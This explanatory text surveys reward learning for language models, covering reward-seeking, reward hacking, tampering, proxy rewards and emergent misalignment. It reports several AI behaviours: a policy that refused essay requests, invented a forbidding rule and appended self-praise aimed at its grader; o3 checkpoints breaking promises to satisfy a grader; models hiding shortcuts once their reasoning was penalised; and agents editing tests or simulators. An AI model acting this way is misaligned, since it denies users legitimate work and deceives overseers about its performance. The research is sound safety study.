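If some tests are wrong, a policy that aims to write correct and readable code, as the designer wanted, may not earn the maximum reward. Training may still produce a policy with that aim, because training stops well before the maximum and the starting policy may favour that aim.

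When several aims score equally well, the framework distinguishes them by factors other than reward, such as which aims pretraining makes familiar and which take the least computation to act on. Developers also select among aims when they test a model before release. For example, they might offer it a high score for doing something plainly harmful. An agent that only wants the score accepts and so reveals its aim, while an agent that wants to be deployed for some later purpose has a reason to decline. This kind of test can therefore remove the first agent and leave the second.

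*Physics of RL* (2026) turns part of the framework into equations. On one type of task, let p be the share of attempts in which a model reasons about how it will be scored, s its average reward in those attempts, and l its average reward in the others. Then

J = p × s + (1 − p) × l.

If one logit controls p, the slope of J with respect to that logit is p(1 − p)(s − l). Suppose the model reasons about its score in one attempt in 1,000, and this raises the average reward from l = 0.6 to s = 0.8. The slope is then 0.001 × 0.999 × 0.2, or about 0.0002. Nearly all of the model's practice is at doing the task without such reasoning, so l may rise to match s. If it does, the slope falls to zero and reward-seeking stays rare. Reward-seeking spreads on a single type of task only if its advantage is large enough to last, or if the model gets better at it unusually fast.

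Training on many types of task can favour reward-seeking over skills specific to each task. Suppose training on one type strengthens reward-seeking on every other type a tenth as much as on its own, while the specific skills don't transfer. With 100 types, reward-seeking on each type gets 1 + 99 × 0.1 = 10.9 times the reinforcement it would get if that type were trained alone, while the specific skills grow no faster. In the simulations, the rarer reward-seeking was at the start, the more types of task were needed for it to become dominant. The relationship was nearly linear on a log-log plot.

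The equations predict that more diverse training makes reward-seeking more likely, but the prediction depends on assumptions nobody has yet tested on a language model. They sort every attempt into one of two kinds and assume that skill at the task doesn't improve a model's skill at reward-seeking. A reader of the post also objected that arithmetic transfers between tasks and has nothing to do with reward-seeking. If general problem-solving transfers just as well, diverse training favours it too. *Physics of RL* proposes experiments with small models in which researchers would set the initial advantage and measure the transfer directly.

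### Changing what a model believes about its grader

A model's behaviour in training can't show whether it is doing what its users want or what its grader rewards, as long as the two agree. Højmark and colleagues, at OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, distinguished these cases by changing what a model believes and checking whether its behaviour changed to match.

They trained copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as style guides, news articles and meeting transcripts. In one copy's documents, OpenAI's automatic grader prefers *list comprehensions*, a compact way of building a list in the programming language Python, and users prefer ordinary loops. In the other copy's documents the preferences are reversed. The measure is

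gap = (share of comprehensions when the grader prefers them) − (share of comprehensions when users prefer them).

The score is 100 percentage points for a model that always follows the grader, −100 for one that always follows users, and 0 for one that ignores both.

The documents never describe how an AI system behaves, because a model might imitate the description. The researchers set two preferences against each other because a model told only about the grader might reasonably infer that users want the same thing. They also avoided stating the preference in the prompt, because a capable model may recognise a test. In one transcript, a model concluded that it should side with users because graders would reward it for doing so.

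To check their method, the researchers first trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, one each to please the grader, users and OpenAI's leadership. The method usually identified whom a version had been trained to please. The exception was the version trained to please users, which leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four sets of coding tasks. The original model already favoured the grader, and the researchers think this version had learned its new preference less thoroughly than the other two.

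They then tested four checkpoints from a training run of OpenAI's reasoning model o3. The run was meant to improve capabilities and included no safety training. Across 14 sets of coding tasks and three matters of style, the gap in the grader's favour trended upward during the run, whether the grader was set against users, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional European law. Gaps in pairs without the grader changed comparatively little, so the later checkpoints had not just become more responsive to documents of any kind. The rise was clear on short Python problems and on a task about promises, but results were mixed on two other sets the researchers examined closely.

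The task about promises also tested something more consequential than style. The model must promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, then finds that it can't finish the job without that tool. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the job finished |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
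| Late | 87% | 9% |

The 9% is the more informative figure, because it shows that the late checkpoint mostly kept its word once it had learned that the grader rewards honesty, even though its developers supposedly wanted the job done. The 87% doesn't show that the documents taught the checkpoint to lie, since it had broken the promise about as often before it saw any. A second task, in which the model has an incentive to falsify a report, produced similar results.

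Højmark and colleagues also tested a copy of gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had trained on coding problems with editable tests. The copy had learned to edit the tests. On short Python problems where the choice was between comprehensions and loops, the average gap in the grader's favour was 33 percentage points for the original model and 86 for the copy. The same comparison for a different model, Kimi K2.5, gave 2 and 15 points, so the size of the effect varies widely.

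These results favour Christiano's expectation over the claim that policy-gradient training will leave reward-related aims weak. In at least one large run, behaviour came to depend more on what the grader was said to reward and less on what developers wanted. The results are also what we would expect from Turner's concession, since o3 began with plenty of knowledge about graders for training to reinforce.

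They do not refute his remaining prediction. A model that uses single quotation marks to please a grader still writes the program. Nobody gave these models a chance to get reward without doing the task, or to alter the reward signal. The study's definition of reward-seeking also covers both a model that values approval for its own sake and one that seeks approval to protect some other aim, which are separate rows in the table of aims above. The upward trend comes from one run, measured mostly on short tasks. That run did not vary the diversity of training, so it can't test the prediction of *Physics of RL*.

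### The same reward under different instructions

If a reward does not determine a policy's aim, something else may be able to steer it. *Inoculation prompting* tries to do this by changing the instructions a model sees during training. The method is a response to *emergent misalignment*, in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly in unrelated situations.

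Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, used GRPO to train the language model Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct on 103 programming problems whose tests they had deliberately made wrong, so that a correct program would fail. The system prompt included hints about ways to cheat, such as ending the program before any test ran or copying the expected answers. They then tested the model in conversations with an automated auditor and in two invented office scenarios. In one, it could use blackmail to stop the installation of a system for monitoring AI. In the other, it could frame a colleague to gain influence.

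Models that learned to cheat became more misaligned on these evaluations. Other models were trained on the same problems with the same reward, but their training prompt added that the only goal was to pass the tests and that reward hacking counted as aligned behaviour in this case. These models also learned to cheat, but their misalignment scores were very close to those of models that never learned to.

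Without the instruction, cheating was disobedient, so rewarding it may also have strengthened whatever disposes a model to disobey, whereas with the instruction, the same actions were a way of following instructions. This is an interpretation, since the evaluations measure behaviour and not what the updates strengthened, but it fits the red dock example, where the same reward supported two aims and the starting point determined which one the policy learned.

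Jose and Stastny found the effect in their own setting, as Anthropic researchers had in theirs in 2025, but note that Golechha and colleagues (2026) saw no measurable benefit on the models they tested.

Jose and Stastny mainly wanted to know whether they could implant the idea in advance, so that nobody would have to control the later prompts. They trained the model on about 56,000 invented documents that described reward hacking as a useful way to find flaws in tests. The model then generated favourable descriptions of reward hacking and arguments defending that view in debate. After the same reinforcement learning, however, it became more misaligned than models trained without the documents. Its runs scored 0.37 to 0.55 for misalignment on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the other models.

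Documents did steer later learning in a control experiment. They linked reward hacking to particular ethical opinions, and models that learned to reward hack then expressed those opinions. Jose and Stastny infer that documents can create a new association more easily than override an old one, such as the link between cheating and being a bad actor.

Højmark and colleagues used the same kind of documents. Their method needs the implanted belief to affect behaviour immediately, which it visibly did, but not to govern what the model learns later. The failure in *Shallow Beliefs* therefore doesn't directly count against the o3 results. It is another reason to distrust a negative result, though, because a model that can recite a belief about its grader may not be acting on it.

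### Bad behaviour that waits for a cue

A policy can also learn to behave differently in different contexts, and an evaluation without the right context won't reveal the difference. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) tested three common remedies for emergent misalignment and found this problem with each. Most of their experiments used supervised training on written examples, so the results show more about what a model can learn than about what reinforcement learning usually teaches.

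The first remedy is to dilute the bad examples with good ones. The researchers trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest harmless dishes without fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to ordinary questions. When a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none for a road trip. In another mixture, 20% of the examples contained insecure code. The rate of misaligned answers was below 0.4% on standard questions and 22.3% when the prompt asked for the answer as a Python string.

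The second remedy, adding good examples afterwards, worked better. After training on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless conversation, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 0.41% of the time with the coding prompt. This rate is low, but still about ten times the rate without that prompt.

The third remedy was inoculation prompting. The researchers trained GPT-4.1 on examples in which the assistant answered personal questions as Adolf Hitler would have, with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Without a system prompt, most of the resulting models rarely or never gave their name as Hitler. With the training instruction restored, they gave it nearly every time, and some also gave it when told *never* to adopt an unexpected character. When the inoculation prompt was worded differently, a much narrower range of prompts triggered the behaviour.

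Reinforcement learning differs from this set-up in that a model learns from its own responses, which often include written reasoning. To approximate learning from its own responses, Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to give wrong answers to trivia questions under an inoculation prompt, using either its own answers or another model's. When they repeated the prompt afterwards, about 12% of its responses to unrelated questions were misaligned if it had trained on its own answers, and 22% if it had trained on another model's. Training on its own answers also stopped prompts that only resembled the training prompt from triggering misalignment. This advantage did not hold for every model. Including reasoning in the training examples also reduced misalignment but did not eliminate it.

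The remedies did lower the rate of bad behaviour, even when the cue was present. But a policy that does well on standard questions may have lost the behaviour or may still show it when fishing trips come up. To find out which, a developer has to test with cues from the training data, which requires knowing which examples were bad.

### Penalizing what a model writes in its reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they act. This reasoning gives an incomplete view of their aims, though it seems more direct than the view their behaviour gives. In tests designed to draw out reward-seeking, Højmark and colleagues found that two o3 checkpoints wrote about their grader in 30% to 32% of transcripts and took actions aimed at the grader in 39% to 42%.

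Penalizing a model for writing that it plans to cheat changes the probability of writing those words, because written reasoning is itself a series of actions. Suppose 30% of a model's attempts solve a task honestly, 30% fail honestly, 30% pass by a shortcut and mention it, and 10% pass by a shortcut without mentioning it. Every pass gets a reward of 1, and mentioning a shortcut subtracts 1, so the average reward is 0.4. The advantage is −0.4 for a shortcut the model mentions and +0.6 for one it doesn't, the same as for an honest solution.

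*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Google, 13 October 2026) describes such a case. In one training run, Google accidentally exposed the model's written reasoning to a penalty for taking shortcuts. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61%, while the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. A developer who read only the reasoning would have seen what looked like a large improvement. Google cites the run as an example of why it does not penalize what a model writes in its reasoning.

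## When the reward is only a proxy for the goal

In the Stanford lecture, forward velocity was a suitable reward for the walking robot, which learned to fall forwards only because the training batch was small. But suppose each attempt lasted one second, and a robot that threw itself forwards covered 1.2 metres while one that took careful steps covered 0.8. Falling would then be the best policy under the reward, and larger batches would make training more likely to find it.

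Forward velocity here is a *proxy reward*, which stands in for the designer's goal but can fail to match it. The *true reward* would score every attempt as the designer wants. Designers train on proxies because the true reward is usually impossible to write down or impractical to compute for every attempt.

### When a proxy is safe

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a proxy and a true reward *hackable* if some change of policy, from π to π′, raises one and lowers the other:

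J_proxy(π′) > J_proxy(π) and J_true(π′) < J_true(π).

A proxy and the true reward are an unhackable pair if no change to the policy that increases the proxy makes the true result worse. Training on such a proxy may still bring no benefit.

Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. For now, its policy is a fixed list of rooms that it cleans every time.

| True value of attic, bedroom, kitchen | Proxy value | Change that raises the proxy and lowers the true reward |
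|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 | None |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | From bedroom and kitchen to attic alone |
| 1, 1.5, 2 | 1, 1, 1 | None |
| 1, 1.5, 3 | 1, 1, 1 | From kitchen alone to attic and bedroom |

The designer can leave out one room safely but not two, and can ignore small differences in value but not large ones.

The two safe cases become unsafe once the robot may act at random. In the first row, the robot could then clean each room with a separate probability. The proxy return is the probability of cleaning the attic plus the probability of cleaning the bedroom, and the true return also adds the probability of cleaning the kitchen. If the robot cleans the attic 10 percentage points more often and the kitchen 20 points less often, the proxy return rises by 0.1 and the true return falls by 0.1.

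Skalse and colleagues prove that this happens in every environment with finitely many states and actions. Two per-step rewards are unhackable over all stochastic policies only if they rank every pair of policies identically or if one of them gives all policies the same return. A reward that gives all policies the same return is useless for training, so a useful proxy is unhackable only if it ranks policies exactly as the true reward does.

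The reason is that expected return is linear in the visit frequencies. Picture each policy as a point whose coordinates are its visit frequencies, and each reward as an arrow in the direction that raises its return fastest. Scale both arrows to length 1, and let φ be the angle between them. Now move the policy's point a small distance along the proxy's arrow minus the true reward's arrow. For each unit of movement along that combination,

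the proxy return changes in proportion to 1 − cos φ,

the true return changes in proportion to cos φ − 1.

The first change is positive and the second is negative unless φ is zero, in which case the rewards rank policies identically. Even at an angle of 10 degrees, where the two rewards nearly agree, the changes are +0.015 and −0.015. The argument doesn't apply if one reward is the same for all policies, because its arrow then has no length. The move is always possible from a policy that gives every action some probability, because Skalse and colleagues show that small changes to such a policy can produce any small change in visit frequencies that the environment permits.

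### Fewer policies, and what the theorem leaves out

The problem remains even if we consider only policies that score nearly the maximum on the proxy, or only policies that are almost deterministic, because both sets still allow small changes in every direction.

Restricting the policies to a finite set, such as all the deterministic ones, helps. As long as the set contains at least two policies with different visit frequencies, every true reward has some unhackable proxy that ranks the policies differently without being constant. One can be found by treating the true reward as a vector and rotating it gradually towards a reward that reverses the order of some pair. Any pair must tie before it reverses, and a reward that only turns a strict preference into a tie is unhackable. With a continuous range of policies, some pairs are so close in return that even the slightest rotation reverses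 them.

The set of safe proxies may still be small. Skalse and colleagues examined an environment with two states, two actions and four deterministic policies. Rewards can produce 12 of the 24 possible strict orderings of these policies. In each of the 12, only one pair of policies can be made to tie without making all four tie.

Policy-gradient training can't use this escape directly, because a softmax policy gives every action a nonzero probability. But a neural network shares its weights across states, so it may be unable to adjust the action probabilities in each state separately. The policies it can represent may therefore form an infinite set in which some directions of change are impossible. Some such sets allow a safe proxy and others don't, and the paper gives an example of each.

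The theorem proves that a harmful change exists, but training may never make that change, and the harm may be tiny, since even a loss of one millionth of a point counts. The definition is also symmetric, so it includes cases that shouldn't worry anyone. For example, a dishwashing robot's reward is hackable if some policy would solve climate change and leave the dishes dirty, but the robot is very unlikely to find that policy.

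Skalse and colleagues acknowledge these limits but still conclude that learned rewards are almost certainly hackable "and so cannot be safely optimized". Their proof does not establish the second half of that claim. The theorem rules out one kind of guarantee, but whether a particular proxy fails has to be tested by experiment. In a 2022 study that Skalse and colleagues cite, Pan and colleagues built proxies for nine settings, and training led to reward hacking in five.

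### Stopping at the means

A small error in a reward can produce the worst possible behaviour. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) show this with an example that has three states: a common state, a means and an end, with rewards of 0, −1 and M. The agent starts in the common state, and each time it tries to leave, it reaches the means with probability ε. Moving on from the means always takes it to the end, and from there it returns to the common state. It can also stay in the common state or at the means for any number of steps. Its goal is to maximise average reward per step.

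Let M be 100 and ε be 0.01. An agent that always moves on spends an average of 100 steps in the common state, plus one at the means and one at the end. It therefore earns 99 in a round of 102 steps, or 0.97 per step. Now suppose the designer uses a proxy that is correct except that it gives the means a reward of 5, a twentieth of the reward for the end.

| Policy | True reward per step | Proxy reward per step |
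|---|---|---|
| Always move on | 0.97 | 1.03 |
| Stay in the common state | 0 | 0 |
| Go to the means and stay there | −1 | 5 |

The best policy under the proxy is the worst under the true reward. A much smaller error in the proxy would lead to the same result, because staying at the means is the best policy under the proxy whenever its proxy reward is more than 0.99, which is less than 1% of the reward for the end.

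The failure depends on the end being hard to revisit. If the agent left the common state one time in ten, a round would take 12 steps and moving on would earn 8.75 per step under the same proxy, so the reward of 5 would do no damage. The failure also requires a means that is easy to occupy and promising, but unrewarding in itself.

A designer may add such a reward by hand to encourage progress, as with the bonuses for approaching the dock. A potential-based bonus would avoid the problem here because it rewards a change of state, so an agent that stays put receives nothing.

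The same error can enter through human judgements. In a common method, people compare pairs of short clips of behaviour, and an algorithm finds rewards that explain their choices by what happens within each clip. But people also judge a clip by where it is leading. Marklund and colleagues prove that if people choose this way between single moves from the same state, with enough comparisons the learned reward equals each state's long-run value, apart from a constant. In the example, if the value of the common state is 0, the value of the means is 97 and that of the end is 99. The learned reward is almost the same for the means and the end, so the agent stays at the means.

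In a 2018 experiment, Ibarz and colleagues trained an agent on the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* with a learned reward. The player has to climb a ladder to get a key. The agent climbed to the top rung and stayed there.

Marklund and colleagues also imagine an AI therapist for people with obsessive-compulsive disorder. Human therapists ask a patient to resist a compulsion for a minute, then for longer. A reward learned from their transcripts may give credit for each short success. Since a cured patient leaves and earns the AI no more reward, the highest-scoring AI therapist might repeat one-minute exercises forever.

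Van Roy (2025), in *Reward Learning*, describes a possible correction that assumes people judge a clip by its rewards plus the value of its final state, and learns the two separately. It would have to separate them very accurately, because even a very small error is enough to cause the problem in the three-state case. The proof covers only that environment, so it is unknown how often real tasks are this sensitive.

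### Why the proxy and the true reward rise together first

The agent at the top of the ladder had made real progress by learning to climb. Proxies often work well at first and fail later, and a case with three kinds of answer shows why.

Suppose a language model gives weak answers 80% of the time, solid answers 19% of the time and padded answers, which are long and confident but useless, 1% of the time. Only solid answers have a true reward, of 1. The reward model gives 0 to weak answers, 1 to solid ones and 1.5 to padded ones. Applying the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, with coefficient β, gives:

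| β | KL divergence from the start | Solid | Padded | Average proxy reward | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0 | 19% | 1% | 0.21 | 0.19 |
| 1/2 | 0.5 | 58% | 8% | 0.71 | 0.58 |
| 1/4 | 1.6 | 68% | 27% | 1.08 | 0.68 |
| 1/8 | 3.3 | 26% | 74% | 1.37 | 0.26 |
| 1/16 | 4.5 | 1% | 99% | 1.50 | 0.01 |

At first, the proxy reward rises mostly because solid answers replace weak ones, which the reward model correctly scores lower. Once few weak answers remain, the proxy reward can rise further only if padded answers replace solid ones. The reward model scored padded answers too highly from the start, but this mattered little while they were rare.

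A learned reward also tends to become less accurate as training proceeds. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) explains that reward hacking worsens as the policy drifts from the kind of text the reward model was trained on. The reward model learned from people's comparisons of ordinary answers, so it has little basis for scoring strange ones.

Random errors in the proxy alone wouldn't usually make the true reward fall. Suppose the proxy equals the true reward plus independent noise, and the reward and noise are normally distributed with equal variance. Selecting for a high proxy then selects partly for noise that happens to be high, so the true reward rises on average by only half a point for every point of proxy. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) make this argument in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* and infer that a fall in the true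 reward requires some other kind of error, or noise with a different distribution.

### Measuring the rise and fall

Gao and colleagues wanted to plot the true reward during training. This would have required an enormous number of human judgements, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They labelled 100,000 comparisons with the gold model and used them to train and test proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then trained policies on the proxies with PPO, a policy-gradient method, and scored the results with the gold model.

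The gold score rose and then fell. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the curve closely followed

gold score = d × (a − b log d),

where a and b are constants fitted to the data. Setting the slope to zero puts the peak at log d = a/b − 1, and the whole gain is gone at log d = a/b. By this formula, a policy that moves about 7.4 times as far in KL divergence as it did to reach the peak ends up no better than it started.

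Larger proxy models and more comparisons improved gold scores, but the proxies learned almost nothing from fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. A larger policy gained less from training, though its score peaked at nearly the same divergence.

These models belong to the GPT-3 generation, but later work has found the same pattern elsewhere. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the same formula to methods that learn from comparisons without a separate reward model. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026), Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues trained models for clinical counselling and creative writing. The reward model's score kept rising, while results on outside benchmarks eventually declined.

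In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used gpt-oss-120b as the gold judge and trained smaller judges to imitate its scores from 0 to 9. They then trained three language models with GRPO on the smaller judges' scores. When the smaller judges scored without reasoning first, most of the resulting policies eventually received the maximum of 9 from them, but the gold judge's scores had fallen for all the policies by the end of training. Using a larger judge for training raised the peak in the gold judge's scores and delayed the fall, but didn't prevent it.

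When the smaller judges had learned to reason from the gold judge's own reasoning, the gold score kept rising. But when asked for a 350-word essay on habits for success, one policy refused, invented a rule that forbade such essays, and added a note praising its refusal. It did much the same in more than 100 examples that the researchers inspected. This policy scored 89.6% on the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, a public benchmark with a different judge, ahead of Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%. A rising gold score can't by itself show that training is going well, because the gold judge is also a proxy.

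### Early stopping and KL penalties

If the true reward rises before it falls, a designer can try to stop at the peak. The proxy keeps rising past that point, so finding the peak requires a better measure of the goal. Careful human evaluation of ten saved versions of a policy can provide one, and it takes far less human effort than scoring every training attempt. But the essays show that the evaluators have to read the answers. Also, each time a designer selects a version by its evaluation score, that score becomes a target too.

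Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, estimate how far one can safely go. In their model, the best achievable true gain grows in proportion to

√min(log M, K),

where M is the number of comparisons behind the reward model and K is the KL divergence that the designer allows. Beyond K ≈ log M, apart from constants, more optimization can't extract more information about what people want. Doubling the data therefore justifies only about 0.7 more units of divergence. Between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, the range they tested, √log M grows by just 40%.

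The formula fitted their measurements well, though log M without the square root fitted almost as well for the smallest proxy. They used a gold reward model instead of people, and selected or reweighted existing responses without training a policy. Gao and colleagues found that, for a similar gain, reinforcement learning uses much more KL divergence than selecting the best of several responses. A budget measured by selection may therefore be wrong for a policy-gradient run.

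A KL penalty is the usual way to limit the divergence during training. In the table of solid and padded answers, it works if β is near 1/4 and fails if β is 1/16. Even at the best setting, only about 70% of answers are solid. Gao and colleagues found that the penalty did not improve the gold score at a given divergence and so acted much like early stopping, although they warn that this may depend on their settings. In experiments by Liu and colleagues, the gold score fell even with a penalty.

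The penalty can even do harm. In one setting in *Wrong the Same Way* (2026), training without a penalty reduced the share of accepted answers that were reward hacks. Raising the penalty coefficient to 0.3 removed this benefit and cut accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%, because it held the policy to the starting model's mix of honest answers and hacks. Some recent training recipes leave the penalty out, according to *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026).

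Another approach is to correct the proxy as it fails. Baldo and colleagues have a language model periodically read training responses and write penalties for bad habits that the reward model seems to favour. A judge then applies the penalties to every response. The penalties allowed longer training and gave better final results, but the method can only catch habits that the language model identifies as bad.

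In theory, limited optimization of a poor proxy can be worthwhile. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) prove that, under mild conditions, some proxy containing very little information about the true reward still improves on doing nothing if the designer limits optimization enough. They call this Goldilocks' Law. The result doesn't specify how much the designer must limit optimization.

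Their other main result concerns an agent without such a limit, which knows its environment and finds the exact maximum of the proxy. They prove that a safe proxy must contain at least

(1/p) × D

bits of information about the true reward. Here p is the highest chance such an agent has, averaged over possible environments, of bringing about any one chosen outcome. D grows as safe outcomes become rarer. They argue that for a coding agent in a company the total would be prohibitive.

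Whether a designer could supply the required information depends on the numbers. Suppose p is one in a million, the safety threshold is an average true reward of 0.5, and an agent pursuing an unrelated goal would get about 0.001. Then D is about 4 bits and the bound is 4 million bits, or half a megabyte. A designer could supply that much. The bound becomes prohibitive only if safe outcomes are far rarer or particular outcomes are far harder to reach. The proof also assumes that learning the value of one outcome reveals nothing about others, or nothing outside a known group of similar ones. People's preferences are more regular than that, so the theorem supports caution about extreme optimization more than it supports the claim that catastrophe is inevitable.

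### A reward inside the world

Marklund and colleagues illustrate catastrophe with a hypothetical coding agent that runs the software for an electricity grid. Its reward depends on the number of outages and on whether its code passes tests in a simulator. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them, and it edits the simulator so that its code keeps passing the tests. Marklund and colleagues compare this to reports of coding agents that changed unit tests to improve their scores.

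Loosening the thresholds exploits a gap in what the reward measures, whereas editing the simulator changes how the reward is computed. Researchers call the second kind of behavior *reward tampering*. The usual picture of reinforcement learning makes tampering easy to overlook, because it shows a policy acting on an environment and a fixed function returning rewards. In practice, the reward comes from a program, a sensor or a person, all of which are part of the world the agent acts in.

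Suppose a designer wants a robot to stay out of a hall. The reward is −1 for each step in the hall and 0 for each step elsewhere, but a panel in the hall stores the −1, and touching the panel changes it to +1. In a ten-step attempt, the robot can enter the hall and touch the panel on the first step, then stay there. It loses 1 on the first step and gains 1 on each of the other nine, for a recorded return of 8, compared with 0 for staying out. Under the reward the designer intended, those ten steps are worth −10.

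*Causal Machine Learning* (2022), a survey, describes a similar grid and writes the recorded reward as R(s; Θₜ), where Θₜ is the setting of the reward function at time t. The designer intends a fixed setting Θ*, but the agent's actions can change Θₜ.

The derivation of the policy gradient still holds here. If the state includes the panel's setting, the recorded reward is an ordinary per-step reward, and touching the panel is an ordinary action with a high return. The transition probabilities drop out of the gradient formula, but they still depend on the agent's actions, so an action can alter later rewards by changing the state. Training will reinforce tampering if the policy tries it often enough for the higher recorded reward to affect its updates, whether or not the policy is reward-seeking.

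In principle, a reward could penalize every form of tampering if the state recorded its effects, so Skalse and colleagues treat tampering as a special case of reward hacking and regard the boundary between the two as imprecise. The distinction is still useful in practice because the remedies differ.

In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) distinguish tampering with the reward function from tampering with its inputs, and give design principles that remove the incentive for each. According to *Causal Machine Learning*, these solutions cut the causal links through which the agent could gain from tampering.

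The robot's designer could record each attempt and score it afterwards with a copy of the original reward function, stored where the robot can't reach it. The ten steps in the hall then score −10, whatever the panel shows. A coding agent's designer can run the original tests on another machine. This protects the function but not its inputs, so a robot that covers the camera or a coding agent that writes a false log still gets a false score.

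Even a policy that only writes text can affect how its grader works. The policy that refused to write essays marked the end of its response and then added a note of praise, so that the note might look like part of the evaluation. When people give the scores, there is no original copy to protect. The survey calls influencing the users whose judgements train a reward model *feedback tampering*.

Shorter attempts also limit what an agent can gain by tampering. If each attempt in the hall lasted one step and someone reset the panel afterwards, the robot would lose 1 unit of reward by touching it and gain nothing. But a robot trained this way would learn nothing about goals that take ten steps to reach.

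## Why open-ended tasks are hard to reward

A kitchenware company considering a branch in Japan asks a language model with web search for a report on the country's older consumers up to 2050. This is an *open-ended task* because many different reports would be acceptable, no fixed check decides whether one has succeeded, and the company leaves part of what it wants unsaid. Such tasks are common. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that open-ended writing, such as advice, brainstorming and fiction, makes up 56% of language model use.

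The company's goal, like the goal of writing a story that a particular reader will find funny, is easy to express as a trajectory-level reward in principle, but the reward itself is hard to write down. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) show in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* that a correct reward exists whenever some behaviour would satisfy the user, because a designer could in theory reward only that behaviour.

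### Checks that cover part of the task

A designer might start with checks that a program can run: every link opens, the columns of figures add up, the forecast runs to 2050, and the report is under twenty pages. Each check is worth a quarter of a point. A correct and well-sourced forecast of demand for hearing aids can then earn full marks even if the assignment was about something else, because none of the checks tests whether the report answers the question.

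Comparing each report with a model answer doesn't work either. *CompareDR* (Wu, Zhu et al., 2026), a benchmark for research reports, describes two reports on this same market. One estimates total demand under three scenarios and shows how much the forecast depends on assumptions about income and spending. The other divides older people by age, income and living arrangements, and suggests that those living alone may need home care and deliveries while active retirees spend on travel. Both are useful, but a reward for resembling the first would penalize the second. Tests avoided this problem in the median task by accepting any program that worked, but a report can't be tested by running it.

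### Several qualities, one number

The designer could instead score several qualities separately and add up the weighted scores. Wu and colleagues give 30% of the weight each to meeting the request and to evidence, and 20% each to insight and readability. In their comparison of nine research systems, OpenAI's ChatGPT Deep Research scored 83.08 and LongCat-DeepResearch scored 82.62. LongCat is made by Meituan, where several of the study's researchers work. ChatGPT's reports had better evidence and were easier to read, while LongCat's had better reasoning.

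Moving five percentage points of weight from readability to insight would put LongCat ahead by about 0.15 points. A policy trained on the new weights would learn to write somewhat different reports, and we can't determine which weights are right from facts about Japan or kitchenware.

Experts don't agree on how much each quality of a research report should count. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, a study from the Allen Institute for AI, Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026) asked experts to rank research reports and to rate them on separate qualities. One expert's rankings mostly followed their own ratings of relevance and coverage, while another expert cared much more about whether the cited sources supported the claims.

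A designer with a single client can ask which of two reports is better, but the client may have no general answer. In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel and colleagues quote the philosopher Ruth Chang's remark that a stick can't be greater than a billiard ball except in some respect, such as mass or length. Likewise, one report may be better for the board and the other for the sales team, with neither better overall. A designer who uses a single reward has to rank them anyway, because a single reward requires any two outcomes to be comparable.

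### What the client did not say

The company didn't ask the system to keep its plans secret, because any human consultant would have kept them secret without being asked. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of scoring criteria, has a separate category for users' unstated expectations.

A reward with no term for secrecy gives it zero weight. Suppose a report scores 7 when the system relies on public sources, and 7.5 when it also emails Japanese retailers, names the client and asks what they would order. Training favours the emails, although the designer never decided that half a point justified revealing the client's name. Leike and colleagues warn more generally that if an evaluation leaves out some aspect of the outcome, the agent may push that aspect in an arbitrary direction.

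The designer can add a reward term for keeping information confidential once someone thinks of it, and then another that penalizes copying a rival's paid study. A KL penalty toward a reference policy preserves some of the desired behavior that these terms miss, but a reference policy that has only answered questions may not tend to keep information confidential when it writes to strangers.

### Results that come late or never

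The company wants a good decision, so the designer might reward the decision's result. But the branch would take years to show a profit or a loss, and the forecast runs to 2050. If the company stays out of Japan, nobody will ever learn how the branch would have done.

The results are also noisy. Suppose a good report raises the chance that a new branch is profitable from 50% to 60%. The designer would need about 49 branches opened after good reports and 49 after ordinary ones before the random error in the comparison was as small as the difference. Training can require hundreds of thousands of scores, so the designer has to rely on somebody's immediate judgement of how good a report seems.

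### Work the evaluator cannot check

The company can't easily make that judgement because it didn't know the market, which is why it ordered the report. Leike and colleagues list other work that people struggle to evaluate, including machine code, corporate networks and folded proteins.

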